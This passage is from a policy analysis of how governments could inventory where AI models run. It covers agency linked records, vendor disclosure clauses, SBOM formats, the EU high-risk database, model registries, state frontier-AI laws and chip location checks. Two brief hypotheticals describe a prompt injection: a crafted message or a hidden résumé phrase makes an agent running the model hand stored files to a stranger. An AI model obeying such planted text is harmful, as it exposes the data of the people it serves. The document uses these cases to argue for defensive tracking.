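1. The software starts with M and finds all the weights derived from it, then anything derived from those, until it finds nothing new. Here it finds forms-sorter-2.
2. It finds every endpoint that serves any of these weights. There are two, the forms server and the cloud endpoint.
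3. It finds whatever calls those endpoints. The forms server leads straight to case management. The cloud endpoint leads to the document tool, which is itself an endpoint, so the software repeats the step and reaches case management and the hearings system.

M is therefore running in two places, on the agency's own server and at the cloud company, and two systems depend on it for three uses. The software skips any node it has already visited, so it follows each link at most once and can't get stuck in a loop when two agents call each other. An ordinary computer could search a million links in seconds, so nearly all the work is in collecting them.

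### If the vendor doesn't disclose its model

Now suppose the document tool's vendor won't disclose which model it uses, so row 4 is missing.

| Question | With row 4 | Without row 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Which versions of M are in the record? | M and forms-sorter-2 | The same |
| Where are they running? | Forms server and cloud company | The same |
| Which agency systems depend on them? | Case management and hearings | Case management |
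| For which uses? | Forms, medical records and transcripts | Forms |

The search still finds M at the cloud company, but no longer connects that company to the agency. An official told to remove M would replace the form sorter and mark case management as finished. The document tool would keep sending medical records from the case management system to M, and nobody would check the hearings system. The official might have asked more questions if the search had returned nothing instead of a partly correct result.

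The agency can avoid that mistake by recording what it doesn't know. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, recommends that suppliers explicitly record missing information as a "known unknown". In this example, staff would enter "unknown model" for the document tool. A search for M would then return case management as confirmed for sorting forms and list medical records and transcripts as unconfirmed uses, so the official would know which vendor to ask.

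To locate a model, an agency mainly needs to know which model it is and who serves it. That is much less than the training data and model ancestry that, as Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge, many of the largest model developers treat as trade secrets. Vendors may object that their choice of model is also a trade secret, and disclosure could embarrass a vendor whose expensive "proprietary" model is a lightly modified free one, but the agency could promise to keep the answer confidential.

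If the vendor still refuses, the agency could ask only whether the product uses M. Friedman and Leiserson point to a similar requirement in the defense act for fiscal 2023, under which contractors must certify that they don't use hardware components from three named Chinese companies. A yes-or-no answer reveals little about the vendor's other choices, but it covers only the model named in the question. An agency with 300 products would have to send 300 new questions each time it needed to find another model. The answers would also be reliable only if the vendors knew what their own suppliers used.

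### What purchasing rules and contracts require

Agencies have the most power to demand such information before they sign a contract. OMB's main policy on buying AI is its April 2025 memo, M-25-22. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), contracts should cover, among other things, the vendor's use of government data, ownership of intellectual property, privacy, and how the agency can avoid dependence on one vendor. Agencies also need an authorization to operate before they deploy an AI system. If a system is likely to support a high-impact use, the request for bids should state what documentation vendors must provide.

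These terms give an agency a chance to ask for the model's name, but none of the terms GAO describes requires the vendor to provide it. A vendor could give up all rights to an agency's data and still not disclose which company's model processes it.

Friedman and Leiserson drafted a clause that comes closer. It would require the contractor to keep an inventory of everything in the AI system, including models, datasets, tools and services, in enough detail to judge quickly whether a new risk affects it. They modeled it partly on the payment card industry's security standard, which requires companies to list the software components in their custom programs but doesn't prescribe a format. The contractor would not have to give the inventory to the agency. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that the agency would rely on the contractor's word, though laws against false claims would discourage lying.

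FedTech's *How Federal Agencies Can Inventory and Govern AI Systems With AI-BOMs* (2026) quotes Mitchel Herckis of Wiz, a cloud-security company. He pointed to another OMB memo, M-26-05, and said agencies could consider a clause requiring suppliers to provide, on request, a list of the components in the live version of their product. This would be better for finding a model, because the agency could see the list. But agencies can leave the clause out, and Wiz benefits if they start buying tools to read the lists.

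A short clause for the linked record could require the vendor to name each model its product calls, its version, and the company that serves it, and to report any change within a few days. That would supply the information for row 4 and keep it current.

GAO's findings are a reason to put the disclosure clause in every software contract, not just those for AI. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies and found that vendors sometimes supplied AI the agencies hadn't asked for. The General Services Administration bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a customer-service chatbot as an extra. A clause used only in AI purchases could easily have missed the chatbot.

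Adding terms to existing contracts is harder. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. As a result, it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase. Other agencies that use existing contracts to save time might have the same trouble adding disclosure terms.

None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, so an office that negotiated a good disclosure clause had no regular way to share it. GAO recommended that they start, and all four agreed. The 13 purchases are too few to show how common these problems are across the government.

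### Staff and cost

Agencies also need staff to read what vendors send. Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed, the four plus the Commerce Department, said they had limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At CISA, the shortage delayed work on buying a tool that detects unusual network activity. An agency that asked hundreds of vendors for component lists without hiring people to review them might store the lists unread.

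There is little evidence on what a linked record would cost. Friedman and Leiserson argue that a common format would make it cheaper, because vendors now risk having to present the same facts differently to each customer, but they give no figures. For a rough comparison, one cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks from the Log4j flaw. If a department had 1,000 systems and spent eight hours a year on the links of each, it would spend 8,000 hours a year and reach 33,000 in about four years.

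To break even on staff time alone, the record would have to save, about every four years, as much work as the whole Log4j response took. That seems unlikely, since much of such a response goes into fixing systems rather than finding them. A better reason to keep the record is that officials could start fixing systems on the first day of an emergency, before attackers had spent weeks inside them. Agencies could reduce the work of keeping it by starting with their most sensitive systems, as they did with the encryption inventory, and by automating the links that their own software can detect.

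### Existing formats and guidance

Agencies could build on several existing tools that cover parts of the record. As of early December 2026, these tools were at very different stages.

| Tool | What it could contribute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX | A format for nodes and links | Version 3.1 is a release candidate |
| CycloneDX | A format for components, services and evidence | Version 1.7 is a standard; 2.0 was due in the fall |
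| G7 guidance | A list of facts to record about AI products | Published in May 2026; voluntary |
| NIST's control overlays | Security controls adapted to AI | An outline for one of five planned uses |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Security goals for organizations that use AI | Preliminary draft from December 2025 |
| CISA's continuous monitoring | Regular reports from agency networks | Operating for hardware and software |

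SPDX and CycloneDX are open formats for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Both now also cover AI. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) presents the new version as a "knowledge graph", which is close to the design above. SPDX 3.1 has 76 relationship types, up from 59, and a new section for cloud services that covers their features, subscription terms and configuration.

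With so many types, two vendors could record the same connection differently, and a search for one type would miss the other. Agencies would have to specify which types correspond to "derived from", "served by" and "called by". They may also want to wait before building on version 3.1, because SPDX's *News & Announcements* warned in January that some features might change before the final release. Version 3.0 has reached the draft stage as an international standard (ISO, *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0*, 2026).

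CycloneDX's current version, published as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), covers machine learning models, services and the dependencies between components. CycloneDX announced that version 2.0 would also record what an agent may do, which tools it may call, and what observers have seen it do. It would list the author, evidence and level of confidence for each claim. If the document tool's vendor denied using M but an outside test suggested otherwise, the record could include both claims, and an official could investigate the conflict.

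CycloneDX also plans a way for software to query suppliers directly. An agency could check every night which model a product was using, instead of relying on an answer recorded months earlier. This would be a good way to keep entries current, if suppliers agreed to answer.

These formats have fields for information, but customers still have to decide what to demand. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), with CISA as a co-author, published a list of about 50 elements for AI products. They include the model's identifier, version, producer and fingerprint, the outside services the system calls, and links for "includes" and "derived from". Anyone who can't access the model file should enter its fingerprint as unknown. A vendor that filled in the list honestly would supply most of the information required for row 4.

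The list has gaps for someone trying to locate a model. It puts a model's ancestry in a general description, and groups models used for distillation with those used for fine-tuning. A search based on that description could return student models that contain none of M's weights. The working group also considered recording how much an AI system can decide for itself, but did not make it a separate element. An official could therefore use the list to find M without learning which of its users were agents that can act without approval.

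A bill of materials also describes a product, and every customer may get the same list. The document tool's list could include M without showing that the benefits agency had connected the tool to its hearings system. Only the agency can add rows 6 and 7, so it would still have to keep its own record even if every vendor disclosed everything.

Friedman and Leiserson criticize the G7 list because it isn't mandatory and so can't serve as a minimum. They also think some elements, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. Friedman led the federal government's earlier work on software bills of materials, so he has relevant experience and a stake in the idea. He and Leiserson would start with a shorter list that most suppliers can already complete. Their draft law would allow 540 days to agree on the list and another 180 to require updated purchasing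 rules, so agencies could wait about two years before the new terms reached their contracts. The draft's clause on keeping an internal inventory could go into contracts immediately.

General software lists are more developed. In July, CISA and its partners published the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which updates a 2021 list. The elements apply to all software, but Australia's cybersecurity center, ASD's ACSC (2026), explained that AI may need additional ones. An agency could use an ordinary software list to find a program that loads models, then look for the models.

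NIST's AI guidance is less ready to use. An overlay adapts NIST's catalog of security controls to a particular kind of technology, and an agency could use one to decide how the component inventory should treat model weights. NIST plans overlays for five situations, including single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. It had aimed to release a public draft of the first one early in fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, from January. NIST explained that agencies would be free to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they liked.

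The words "Super Intelligence" in the project's title come from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which directed agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Older documents keep the old terms. Searching agency records for "AI" will now miss records that use only the new terms, but searching by model identifier would find both old and new records.

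The broader *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST requested comments by the end of January 2026 and planned to release a fuller public draft that year. The profile sets out goals for managing risk, so it could help an agency's leaders justify paying for a linked record, but staff would still need a format for the record and a list of the facts it must contain.

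### Continuous monitoring and the June 2026 order

CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM) program already collects information about agencies' computers without waiting for an annual report. Agencies' dashboards show their hardware and software and send data to a federal dashboard, which gives CISA a view across the government.

In *Make the AI Agent a Reportable Asset*, Loeffler recommended that CISA add AI agents to CDM, along with the models, tools and data they use. He argued that an agent with credentials and access to data is as much a cybersecurity asset as a server. The argument is reasonable for agent deployments that last for months, but weaker for helpers that run for six minutes, which could start and stop between reports. Loeffler works for JetStream, which sells software for tracking agents.

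He based the proposal on an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) does not require any agency or company to keep an AI inventory. Three of its provisions might look as if they do:

- **Directives to agencies.** Section 2(c) gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives and other guidance on defending civilian systems, expanding AI-based defensive tools, and helping agencies and others get access to such tools. CISA could choose to include an inventory in a directive, but the section doesn't mention one.
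- **A clearinghouse.** Section 2(d) set up a voluntary collaboration with industry to find flaws in software and distribute fixes. Participants don't have to report which models they run.
- **Early access to powerful models.** Section 3 created a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would also help choose those partners, so it would know some of the model's first users, but not where the model went afterward.

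Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory license or approval for new models. CISA or OMB could still use other powers to order an inventory of the models that agencies use.

If CISA added AI to CDM, automatic reports would help keep the linked record current. They could confirm that the forms server was still running and perhaps which program was loading the model, but they could not confirm row 4, because the connection between the document tool and the cloud company is outside the agency's network. Even inside the network, the reports would depend on the agency's tools. Herckis told FedTech that many agencies still use older cloud security tools, which may not examine the containers that models often run in.

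Links that the agency can't check automatically should therefore expire. If the vendor hadn't confirmed its model in 90 days, the software could change row 4 to "unknown" and remind someone to ask. Officials would see more unknowns, but they would be less likely to trust an answer that had been wrong for months.

A government-wide record would also be useful to attackers, and more useful the more complete it was. Suppose hackers discovered that a certain kind of message makes any agent running on M hand over its files. With a copy of the record, they could find every agency system with such an agent and tell from the listed uses which ones held medical records.

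CISA accepts a similar risk with CDM, since a list of agencies' hardware and software would also help an attacker. But it could reduce the risk by leaving each agency's links with the agency. In an emergency, CISA would send each agency M's identifier, and the agency would search its own record and return the names of the affected systems. An attacker who broke into one agency would then get only that agency's links. CISA would have to limit who could send these searches and log each one, because an attacker with a stolen account could otherwise collect all the links one search at a time.

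Separate records would make searches somewhat slower and dependent on every agency's software working, but that seems better than keeping a single file that lists the weak points of the whole government. Auditors could still examine the records without publishing them. For example, GAO used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to help choose the Defense Department purchases for its April study.

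## Could a similar duty reach companies, developers and data centers?

FISMA applies to information systems that a federal agency uses or operates, and to those that a contractor or other organization runs on its behalf. Most AI runs outside these systems. Even a complete FISMA inventory would leave out a model that a bank uses to screen loan applications, or an unreleased model that a developer's engineers are testing.

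To cover them, lawmakers would have to put a duty on the companies that use AI, the developers that train it, or the data centers and cloud companies whose machines it runs on.

### Companies that use AI

The EU has gone furthest in extending such a duty to companies. Its AI Act requires the European Commission to run a database of "high-risk" AI systems, most of it public. The database covers systems from eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement.

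Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, must register itself and the system before putting it on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of the system. Private companies that only use a high-risk system don't have to register, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database confirms.

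Suppose a vendor uses another developer's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells it to 2,000 European employers, five of them public authorities. The database would have one entry for the tool and five for the public employers, but none for the other 1,995.

The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the vendor must enter, including the tool's trade name and purpose, a short description of its data and logic, whether it is still on the market, and the EU countries where it is available. The vendor doesn't have to name the model or say where it runs, but could volunteer both.

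Some high-risk systems never reach the public list:

- AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply, goes into national registers.
- Certain police, migration and border systems go into a restricted section that only the Commission and some national authorities can open.
- AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, doesn't go into this database unless it also falls under Annex III.

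Most AI isn't high-risk. While preparing its proposal for the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. The Commission treats AI agents like other AI systems, so an agent that ranked job applicants would need one entry, however many times it ran.

A provider must also register a system that falls within one of the eight areas even if it decides the system isn't high-risk, for example because the system does only a narrow preparatory task. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators feared it would create a loophole.

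The final amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the requirement but deleted two fields. One was for a brief statement of the provider's reasons. The other was for the EU countries where the system was available, so the database won't show even a country for these systems. Article 49 still requires providers of some police and migration systems to fill in the deleted country field.

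### A duty to register before the database opens

The same amendment postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2, 2028. It changed the dates for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49 is in Section 5, which kept its old date. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty as formally applicable from August 2, 2026. However, Henning (2026) reported in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the database won't open until the second half of 2027.

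A company could argue that it has nothing to register yet, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, which doesn't apply until December 2027. The vendor of a high-risk system must also upload a declaration that the system meets the requirements in Section 2, which the EU postponed too. The company's reading seems more sensible, but Henning noted that the text could imply a duty to register by August 2026.

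Many older systems may never appear in the database. The Act generally covers a system already on the market when the main rules begin only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 and sold only to private employers could stay out of the database permanently if its design stayed the same. Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, said in the Tech Policy Press article *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the timetable gives companies an incentive to launch riskier systems early.

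Lawmakers could fill the larger gap by making private users register as well, but this would put most of the work on the companies that know the least about the tool. A small employer might not know which model the tool uses, or that it uses one. If each of the 1,995 private employers took two hours to fill out a form, they would spend almost 4,000 hours recording what the vendor could probably export from its customer list in an afternoon. Public entries would also give attackers a list of targets. The EU could get much the same information by requiring vendors to keep customer lists and give them to regulators on request.

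### Registering large models

Developers know much more about their models. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that governments require developers to register every generative model above a threshold of size and capability set slightly higher than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data.

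The proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers would have a reason to ask for evidence of registration. This would put more pressure on developers than a fine alone, because a developer might accept a fine as a cost of doing business but couldn't easily replace customers who refuse to buy.

Hadfield and other researchers later worked out the details in *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024). Under their proposal, developers would register models before release, group them into families, and confirm or update each entry twice a year. Governments could fine a developer a percentage of its annual turnover. Each entry would include the computing used in training, the results of safety tests, the security around the model, and whether its weights are open, but no list of where the model runs.

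McKernon and colleagues compared this with registers in other industries, one of which comes closer to an inventory of locations. US laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, disclose which ones they will handle and who has access, and accept inspections. That duty falls on whoever holds the material, whereas a model register puts it on whoever made the model, so downloaded copies would add no entries.

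The ban on using unregistered open-weight models would also be hard to apply. Suppose an office downloads "forms-sorter-2" and the name isn't in the register. To know whether the model is legal, the office would have to find out whether it belongs to a registered family, but most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. Careful users might avoid all derivatives from small developers, even harmless ones, and the rule would be ignored by careless users.

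### Models that stay inside the developer

Registration before release also misses a model that a developer uses only internally. A company might use such a model to write code or run experiments for months before any customer sees it. Two US states now require developers to report some information about this internal use.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The 70-billion-weight model in the benefits agency's four offices took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a sixteenth of the threshold, so the law wouldn't cover it.

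A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and a developer could write a good one without listing which models its staff use, how many copies are running, or in which data centers.

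The public learns less because a developer must publish a report on a new model only when deploying it, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A model used only within the company requires no such report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has the same thresholds as California's law and nearly the same rules on internal use. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California lets developers set their own reasonable reporting schedules, while in New York a state office must agree to the schedule.

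New York also added something close to a register of large frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars these developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement with their business names, main address, New York offices, major owners and contacts. They must renew the statement at least every two years, and the office will publish a list of the developers that file.

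The list will contain companies, not models. The law applies to any frontier model "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so its reach depends partly on where models run, but developers don't have to report those locations in the statement. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

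One good reason to list companies is that a company keeps its legal identity when it retrains, renames or compresses a model, which avoids much of the trouble of drawing a boundary around the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier rules should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. With New York's list, officials will know whom to call about a model, but they will still have to ask where it is.

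The two state laws also spare small firms. A developer counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. A small company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight frontier model seems to be outside both laws, so it avoids the paperwork but its version goes unreported.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act exempts a provider's own model from the duties for general-purpose models if the provider uses it only internally, the use isn't essential to a product or service for others, and it doesn't affect people's rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 asks developers of the most capable models to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each one, describing how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop or test other models. That description is more specific than the summaries the states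 require, but the report is generally due only when the model goes on the market.

Congress may replace the state rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a national framework. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) called it the latest attempt to override state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws.

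A federal register as strict as the one Hadfield and colleagues proposed would probably be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compared state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding ones failed, while more modest ones that follow existing industry practice became law.

### Cloud customers, big clusters and exported chips

Every running model needs hardware, and the largest models need a lot of it in one place. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, urged the federal government to track data centers that could efficiently produce frontier models. It also called for checks on customers who use large amounts of computing, similar to banks' identity checks.

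President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, adopted much of this approach. It required developers of the largest models to report who owned and possessed the weights, and companies with very large computing clusters to report where those clusters were. The Commerce Department then proposed two rules. The first, in January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs by those customers. The second, in September, would have required quarterly reports from companies planning such training runs or acquiring such clusters. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

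The order came closer than any of the registers to asking where frontier models were. But its thresholds suited training, which takes far more hardware than running a finished model. The September proposal covered clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, performs about 10¹⁵, so a company would have needed roughly

10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips

before it had to report. The appeals office's compressed copy of its model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Lowering the threshold enough to catch that copy would mean collecting reports from nearly everyone who owns a modern AI chip.

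Customer checks have no such lower limit in principle, but they identify who rented the machines, not what is running on them. A cloud company can verify a customer's name, address and payment details without learning whether the customer is running a language model, a weather simulation or nothing at all. A check on customers who rent hardware could also miss the hiring tool's vendor, which might buy answers from a model that another company runs instead of renting machines itself. The vendor's name would then be in that company's billing records.

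Chip location checks serve another purpose. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the rules by shipping chips through other countries. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring a way to verify the location of exported chips. One method would work as follows:

1. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
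2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away by cable.

A quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, assuming nobody has extracted its key, but a slow reply proves little because a busy network or a deliberate delay could also cause it. Officials could use several servers to narrow the chip's location to a country or region, which is enough to notice that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't there.

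A chip's location would reveal nothing about the model running on it. A chip can load a different model every few minutes, and one that never leaves Malaysia can answer requests from anywhere. The hardware could be designed to report a fingerprint of the model's weights as well, but a slightly altered copy wouldn't match, and the reports would let an outsider monitor what customers do on machines they have paid for.

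Even the milder version has met resistance. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible location-tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. If foreign buyers suspect that a chip sends information to the US government, some will buy chips from another country, and the checks will cover fewer of the chips in use.

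Customer checks would require cloud companies to collect identity documents from large numbers of people who have done nothing wrong. A large cloud company already has staff for this, but a small one might have to hire them or turn foreign customers away. The customers that officials most want to find could avoid the checks by using a shell company or a foreign cloud.

### How the duties compare

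| Duty | Who or what it covers | Closest it gets to a location | How officials could enforce it | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | High-risk systems; public bodies that use them | Countries where the system is available | Fines | Vendors, including small ones |
| Proposed model register | Large models, before release | The developer's details | Fines; a ban on unregistered models | Large developers, and users who must check |
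| State rules on internal use | Perhaps a dozen large developers | Offices, in New York's case | Civil penalties | Light for companies this size |
| Cloud customer checks | Customers who rent computing | The customer's address | Audits of cloud companies | Cloud companies and customers' privacy |
| Computing reports | Very large clusters and training runs | The cluster's site | Checks against chip sales and power use | Light, because few companies qualify |
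| Chip location checks | Exported advanced chips | A country or region | Loss of export licenses | Chipmakers and foreign buyers |

The duties on developers and large clusters are the easiest to enforce, because few companies qualify and 100,000 chips are hard to hide. The EU database covers many more companies but depends on each vendor to classify its own system.

If officials combined the records for the hiring tool, they might have the tool's name from the EU database, the model's name from a national register and the data center's address from a computing report. But none of these records would show that the tool uses that model, or that the model runs in that data center. To connect the tool, model and data center, officials would need the kind of information that a vendor or cloud company could supply for an agency's own linked record.

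### Why not follow the harm instead?

For many harms, it doesn't matter where a model is, although the argument so far assumes it does. If the hiring tool unfairly rejects older applicants, the harm to them is the same whether the model runs in Dublin or Virginia. Employment law already forbids the discrimination, and an investigator can begin with a complaint and demand records from the employer. A rule about the harm also keeps applying when the vendor switches models. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledged that existing laws prohibit many of the most troubling things people could do with these models.

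On this view, a register of locations costs a lot to maintain and puts privacy at risk, yet regulators will rarely use the information. They would do better to spend the money on investigators.

That is right for the hiring tool's bias, but it is weaker when one fault affects many users before any of them can see it. Suppose researchers discover that a hidden phrase in a résumé makes the model send the tool's stored files to a stranger. The 2,000 employers have received no complaints, and most don't know they depend on the model. A response that waited for harm would start only after files had been stolen. Following harmful uses also works poorly inside a developer's offices, where there may be no outside user to complain.

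A narrower duty could handle the hidden phrase without a central register. Companies that sell access to models, and vendors that build on them, would record which business customers used which model and when, and keep those records for perhaps two years. A regulator that found a serious fault could order the companies and vendors to identify the affected customers or warn them directly. The records would not need to include prompts or the names of individual users. Lawmakers could exempt small vendors if the companies selling them access kept records of their accounts.

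The duty would cover only hosted models. If one of the 2,000 employers had downloaded an open-weight version and run it on its own server, no seller would have a record of that copy. The developer could publish a warning, but the employer might not see it. Officials could find every such copy only by searching private computers or requiring everyone who downloads a model to give their name, and a fault in a hiring tool hardly justifies either.
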